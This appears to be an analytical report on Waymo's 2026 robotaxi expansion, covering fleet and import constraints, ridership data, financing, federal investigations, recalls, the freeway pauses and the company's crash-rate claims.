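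Security rules could become a bigger problem. DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that, since 17 March 2026, has barred Chinese and Russian companies from supplying the software that connects a car to the outside world or drives it, unless the department authorizes it. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and a similar hardware ban with model year 2030, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Connected Vehicles Rule Effective as of March 17, 2025*. From model year 2027, manufacturers with close enough ties to China or Russia also cannot sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

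Waymo responds by importing the vans without sensors, computers or connectivity and installing its own American-developed system in Mesa. This has worked so far, but the company still depends on how lawmakers treat a Chinese vehicle with an American driving system.

Congress may soon settle that. In September, a Waymo spokesperson told Axios that the company supported the broader aims of the bills then before the House and Senate and intended to comply with their protections. On 3 December, a bipartisan group of two House members and two senators announced an agreement on a ban on Chinese vehicles, according to *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), from the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

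The lawmakers' agreement is not yet law, and it came too late to affect Waymo's 2026 results. It poses a greater risk to the plan for 20,000 vehicles. If Congress blocked further imports, Waymo would need Hyundai to deliver vehicles very quickly. Axios noted that Waymo could also send later Zeekr vans to its overseas services, which would fit its plans for London and Tokyo but would not add American rides.

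### Depots and charging

A larger fleet also needs more places to park, charge and clean the cars, and more people to do the work. Waymo runs some depots itself, and Uber and Lyft run others for it.

Charging should be manageable at the present pace. Waymo's California cars each drove about 170 miles a day in the third quarter. The Ojai has a 93-kilowatt-hour battery, and if it travels three miles per kilowatt-hour, a rough guess for a van of its size, it would use about 60% of that battery on such a day. At 290 miles a day, the distance 36 rides would take, it would need more than one full charge. Making each car much busier would therefore mean taking it off the road more often to charge.

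Space may be harder to find than electricity. The San Francisco depot held about 200 cars when Herger filmed it. To grow from its November fleet to 8,000 cars, Waymo would need room for another 3,500, or about 17 more depots of that size if every car had its own space. It could manage with fewer because many cars are out driving at any time, but demand falls at night, when most of them need somewhere to park.

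### Did Waymo run short of cars or passengers?

The figures so far depend on enough people wanting to ride, and California's third-quarter data raise some doubt about that. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state, 18% more than in the second quarter, but provided 3% fewer rides. Hubbard found that the share of miles with nobody aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. More than four-fifths of the additional miles were driven with nobody aboard.

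Some empty driving is unavoidable because a car has to reach its next passenger, but most of the increase seems to have come from cars with no ride assigned. The miles they drove rose by 50% in one quarter.

Hubbard offered three possible explanations and noted that more than one could be true:

- **Too many cars for the demand.** Waymo kept adding vehicles while ridership was weak in July and August.
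- **Preparation for new areas.** Cars may have been driving in places where Waymo planned to expand.
- **The return to freeways.** Waymo may have spread its cars less efficiently while it was only gradually restoring freeway routes after an earlier pause.

Matthew Raifman, who analyzed earlier data for Hubbard's newsletter, The Driverless Digest, also thought California's growth was flattening but argued that demand alone did not explain it. He had found that the share of miles with a passenger aboard rose from 45% to about 58% as the service matured. That share has now fallen to about 52%.

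Waymo provided fewer weekly rides in California in July and August than in April, almost certainly with a larger fleet, so a shortage of cars cannot explain the drop. Either fewer people wanted to ride or Waymo was offering less useful trips. The loss of freeway routes makes the second explanation plausible.

The Ojai vans may also have contributed to the empty miles. Until mid-August, Waymo could use them in California only for free rides with selected passengers, so they probably spent more of their time empty. There were about 300 of them across three cities, so they could account for only part of the increase.

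Hubbard's data cover the quarter as a whole, so they do not show whether the empty share improved in September, when rides jumped by 24%. If it did, the summer problem was mostly temporary. If it stayed near 48% in Waymo's busiest month in the state so far, the company probably has more cars there than it can use well.

When its cars drive empty, Waymo pays for remote help as well as electricity and tires. Remote staff helped its California cars at 161,824 stops in the quarter. That was about 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter, so remote staff have more to do when the cars drive farther, even without passengers.

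**Waiting times and prices.** If cars were scarce, riders would see long waits or rising fares, but there is little public evidence on either. The best clue is Waymo Premier, a $29.99 monthly plan launched in June for invited customers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Subscribers get priority when the app matches riders with cars, as well as 10% of each fare back as credit (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*).

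People would pay for priority only if they sometimes had to wait, which suggests cars were scarce at busy times, even in the cities where Waymo had the most of them. The 10% credit suggests Waymo also had spare cars at times, because a company that always had more customers than cars would have little reason to reward people for riding more. Waymo may well have both problems, with too few cars on a Friday evening and too many on a Tuesday morning. Buying more cars would help at busy times, but the average car would be used less.

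In the newer cities, the number of cars does seem to have limited the number of rides. Waymo had given rides to nearly 150,000 people from its Dallas waiting list by early August, but it had only about 100 cars there at the start of September. Even at California's September rate of 24 rides per car per day, 100 cars could provide about 17,000 rides a week, or one ride for each of those people every nine weeks. Many of them presumably tried it once and did not come back, but 100 cars still could not have provided frequent rides in a city the size of Dallas.

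Riders in newer cities probably also waited longer. On 1 September, Waymo had about seven cars per square mile in its Los Angeles service area and about one per square mile in Houston, so the nearest free car was probably farther away in Houston.

The size of Waymo's fleet firmly limited how close it could get to the national target, regardless of demand. If all 4,488 cars had matched California's September rate, Waymo would have provided about 750,000 rides a week. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,400 more cars to reach one million, and the summer in California gives some reason to doubt that it could have found enough riders for them right away.

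### Where the money came from

The $16 billion round in February valued Waymo at $126 billion, including the new money. Waymo said Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia led the round.

In October Waymo borrowed another $5 billion, its first debt financing. The lead lenders were the investment firms PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. Waymo has to repay the loan, unlike the February investment, even if its expansion disappoints. The loan also means Alphabet does not have to pay for all of Waymo's growth. Hong noted that Alphabet's shareholders had just reacted badly to the group's spending.

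The cars are a fairly small part of the cost. At about $111,500 each, 4,000 more Ojais would cost around $450 million, less than a tenth of the loan. Buying the 16,000 vehicles needed to expand the fleet from 4,000 to 20,000 would cost about $1.8 billion, or less if many of them were Hyundais. Waymo would also have to pay for depots, chargers and staff, but it had enough money in 2026 to buy every car its ride target required.

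Running the business is much more expensive. Other Bets, Alphabet's segment for Waymo and smaller ventures, had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, or about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. The loss was 43% larger than a year earlier.

Nobody outside Alphabet can tell exactly how much of that loss is Waymo's. If all of it is, the $21 billion Waymo raised in 2026 would cover about ten quarters of losses at the same rate, not counting spending on new vehicles. The money should last longer if the smaller ventures account for much of the loss, and run out sooner if Waymo's costs keep rising with its fleet.

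Reaching one million rides a week would not have changed these results much. Going from half a million to a million would add about 6.5 million rides a quarter. At an assumed average fare of $20, those rides would bring in $130 million, about 6% of the segment's quarterly loss, and Waymo would have to pay for the additional driving out of that revenue.

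## How far did safety problems and the freeway pause slow the expansion?

Safety problems changed how Waymo ran its service in existing cities, but they do not appear to have stopped it from launching in any planned city. Federal agencies investigated its cars' behavior near schools, and the company issued four recalls in 2026. Riders most noticed the loss of freeway routes, which Waymo withdrew twice, for a total of about 14 weeks in 2026 as of 6 December.

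Two federal bodies handled most of the cases. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. A Waymo recall does not usually take cars out of service. The company owns its whole fleet and normally fixes a defect by updating the software or limiting where the cars drive.

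### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child at low speed within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and reported minor injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened an investigation five days later, records that a crossing guard and other children were nearby.

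NHTSA wanted to know whether the car had been careful enough for that place and time. A careful driver would already have slowed down, because even an attentive one may be unable to avoid a child who runs out from behind a parked car. The agency planned to examine how Waymo's software is meant to drive around schools, including how fast, and what the car did after the impact.

The investigation did not restrict Waymo's service. A month after the crash, the company opened four new cities in one day.

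### Stopped school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began before 2026 and was still unresolved in November. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus and passed close to students getting off. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

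Waymo's cars often stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus but then set off again while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December. It considered its latest software good enough and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

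On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, this time after a remote agent's mistake. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty car that was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

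A software update alone could not have prevented that error, because the car had stopped and requested guidance, then relied on the agent's answer.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether Waymo's 2025 recall had stopped its robotaxis from running school bus stop signs (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The period after the fix was much longer than the part of the school year before it, so this majority does not prove that the cars failed to improve. But an effective fix should have left few incidents afterwards.

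### Police, ambulances and fire crews

On 8 July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless cars. NHTSA said it had found "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and others had failed to react to flares, smoke or traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and said the agency would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the companies' solutions, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

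The letter went to the whole industry, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as clearly its main target. First responders had physically taken control of Waymo cars in at least six emergencies by March, according to a TechCrunch investigation cited in The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. One of them was an officer on the way to a mass shooting. In June, another officer had to move a Waymo that was blocking the way to a gas explosion.

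NHTSA's demand did not limit Waymo's growth. In its letter, the agency specified no penalties and began by describing its support for the technology and its efforts to cut red tape (NHTSA, 2026). At about the same time, in July, Waymo announced that it would remove safety drivers in four more cities.

Local politicians were also losing patience. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that disabled Waymo cars probably contributed to severe congestion in San Francisco on 4 July. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked state regulators for new rules on robotaxis at large events and in emergencies. Representative Kevin Mullin, from neighboring San Mateo County, introduced a bill to make companies communicate better with first responders and local officials.

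### Recalls

| Date | Problem | Vehicles | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Setting off again before a school bus had finished loading or unloading | 3,067 | Software, already installed |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded fast roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; permanent fix in development |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, installed by 29 June |
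| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None yet; cars stay off freeways |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software, installed before the filing |

The November vehicle counts come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites another report that gave 3,871 vehicles, the same number as in the June recall.

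The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April, when an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo began restricting its cars that day, using weather controls and map changes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Under those limits, heavy rain can interrupt the service. In May, Waymo paused rides in Atlanta, Dallas and Houston because of flooding and severe weather (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). Much of the 2026 expansion was in Texas and Florida, where heavy rain is common, so a lasting fix matters more to Waymo now than when most of its cars were in Arizona and California.

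### Why Waymo left the freeways in May

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognize the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

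In an account that spread online that week, a passenger on one such ride wrote that the car "blasted through cones" and sped away from police. Waymo responded that its cars safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, SFist (2026) reported. At that rate, the 13 cars in the recall report amount to about one in 30,000 passages between 11 April and 18 May. But Waymo's number presumably includes zones on ordinary streets, where a mistake is less dangerous than one at freeway speed among road workers.

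Waymo confirmed the pause on 21 May, saying it needed to build "recent technical learnings" into its software, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The pause affected freeway service in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Waymo's other seven cities had no freeway service.

The new software was better at recognizing freeway construction zones, gave them higher priority than other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake.

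Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but public freeway rides did not return until the end of July. It probably drove without public passengers during the five weeks in between. On 30 July, Waymo announced that public rides were returning, first in Phoenix, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days.

### Did the pause reduce ridership?

The freeway pause probably reduced ridership in California, but the size of the effect is unclear from the available data. Weekly rides there fell from about 330,000 in April to 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September, when freeways were available again.

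Before the third-quarter figures came out, Hubbard had suggested the pause as a possible cause and predicted that, if the pause was responsible, rides would recover and the average trip would get longer. Rides did recover, and the average passenger trip lengthened from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third. These results are stronger evidence because Hubbard made the predictions in advance.

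But the freeway pause alone doesn't explain why rides kept falling after June, because freeways were closed to riders throughout June and nearly all of July. The low summer average also includes August, when freeway access was returning. Separate figures for July and August might settle whether the pause explains the decline, since a very weak July and a recovering August would fit that explanation well.

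The longer trips are also hard to interpret. The average trip was 4.0 miles in May, when freeways were open for more than half the month. It then rose to 4.25 miles in a quarter when freeways were closed for the first month and reopened only gradually after that. Hubbard thought a larger service area and airport trips might have contributed.

Over the same period, Waymo began charging for rides in its new Ojai vans in mid-August and opened in San Diego on 1 September. Demand may also be seasonal, though the Los Angeles protests probably explain much of the weak summer of 2025.

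A better test would compare cities that lost freeway service with cities that never had it. If rides fell in Los Angeles but kept growing in Orlando, the pause would be a much more convincing explanation. Waymo does not publish monthly rides by city, so outsiders cannot make that comparison.

Waymo's California ridership fell by about 42,000 rides a week, or 13%, from April's level to the summer low. By late July, Waymo's last published national figure was about 140,000 rides a week below what it needed to be on course for one million. Even if the freeway pause caused the whole California drop, that would explain less than a third of the gap. Losses in Phoenix and Miami, and any growth the pause prevented, would explain some of the rest, but Waymo would very likely have fallen behind even with its freeway routes.

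### The second halt, in November

Waymo's summer fix did not solve the problem. Its cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. None caused a collision or injury.

Two of the episodes led California's DMV to act. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down.

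The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public six days later. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the company also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, but planned to continue testing with specialists behind the wheel.

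This halt is more serious than the one in May, when Waymo decided for itself that its cars were ready to return, because the company must now first convince the DMV that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department has given no timetable. Waymo could return to freeways sooner in other states, but doing so before it has a permanent fix would be hard to defend.

California's ride data for November and December are not yet public. If the new halt also reduced ridership by 13%, Waymo would lose about 85,000 rides a week from an assumed 650,000, when it needed its fastest growth of the year. This estimate is rough because the earlier 13% drop may have had other causes and some cities had no freeway service.

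### Waymo's crash record

Waymo defends its safety by comparing itself with human drivers. In one widely quoted comparison, it claimed 90% fewer crashes causing serious injuries over 127 million driverless miles. It raised the figure to 92% in April 2026, and by November it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, Potter reported.

The comparison with human drivers uses crashes per million miles. Companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of Waymo's data. For human drivers, Waymo's researchers use police crash records from the areas where its cars operate. They try to match the types of road and the districts where the cars drive most, because a busy downtown has more crashes per mile than a quiet suburb. They also adjust for injury crashes not reported to the police.

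These choices make the comparison much fairer than using a national average would, but Waymo makes them itself. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Including them is reasonable for estimating how many injuries Waymo prevents if its cars replace typical driving. A sober professional driver would be a tougher standard, and arguably the right one for a taxi company.

The distance, 127 million miles, is also too short to say much about deaths. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would typically have only one or two over that distance. Critics, including the London Assembly's transport committee, have questioned how well the results apply elsewhere.

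Waymo's 127 million miles also provide little evidence about freeways. Its cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, so they reached 127 million around October, before public freeway service began.

In California, Waymo reported 201 collisions to the CPUC in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% more miles. The third-quarter rate was 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the CPUC has published data in this format. The count includes any contact, however minor.

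Many of the extra miles were driven without passengers, but collisions per ride also fell by about 29%, so the empty miles don't explain the whole improvement. The freeway pause may also have affected the numbers by changing where the cars drove. The improvement is encouraging, but one quarter of data doesn't establish a trend.

Neither measure covers most of the driving that worried regulators in 2026. A car that passes a school bus, blocks an ambulance or drives through an empty construction lane does not add to the crash count unless it hits something. Waymo can therefore have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still badly handle situations that people usually understand. The crash record is a good reason to let the cars keep operating, but it does not resolve the DMV's concern about road workers.

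### Did any of this keep a city closed?

No regulator appears to have refused or revoked permission for a city on Waymo's 2026 list because of these incidents. The CPUC approved San Diego and Sacramento in August, five weeks after NHTSA's letter and two weeks after freeway rides began to return. The DMV's November order did not affect service on ordinary streets. All 15 cities stayed on Waymo's list, and the company kept adding cars through every recall.

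Safety work could still have caused delays that Waymo has not disclosed. The flood recall and the first freeway pause both happened between its April and September city counts. Engineers fixing how the cars handle construction zones could not prepare Denver or Tampa at the same time. But by July the company was getting four cities ready for driverless rides while freeways were still closed to its passengers, so the problems did not stop that work.

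Sacramento is the most plausible exception because of local concern about police and fire crews, but Waymo has not said whether this concern influenced its decision to wait. In Washington and New York, the lack of a law allowing driverless service was enough to prevent a launch.

The clearest delay was in cities where service was already open. In August, Waymo expected to start driverless freeway tests in Dallas soon, but the city was still not among the five areas with freeway service when the company paused that service everywhere in November.
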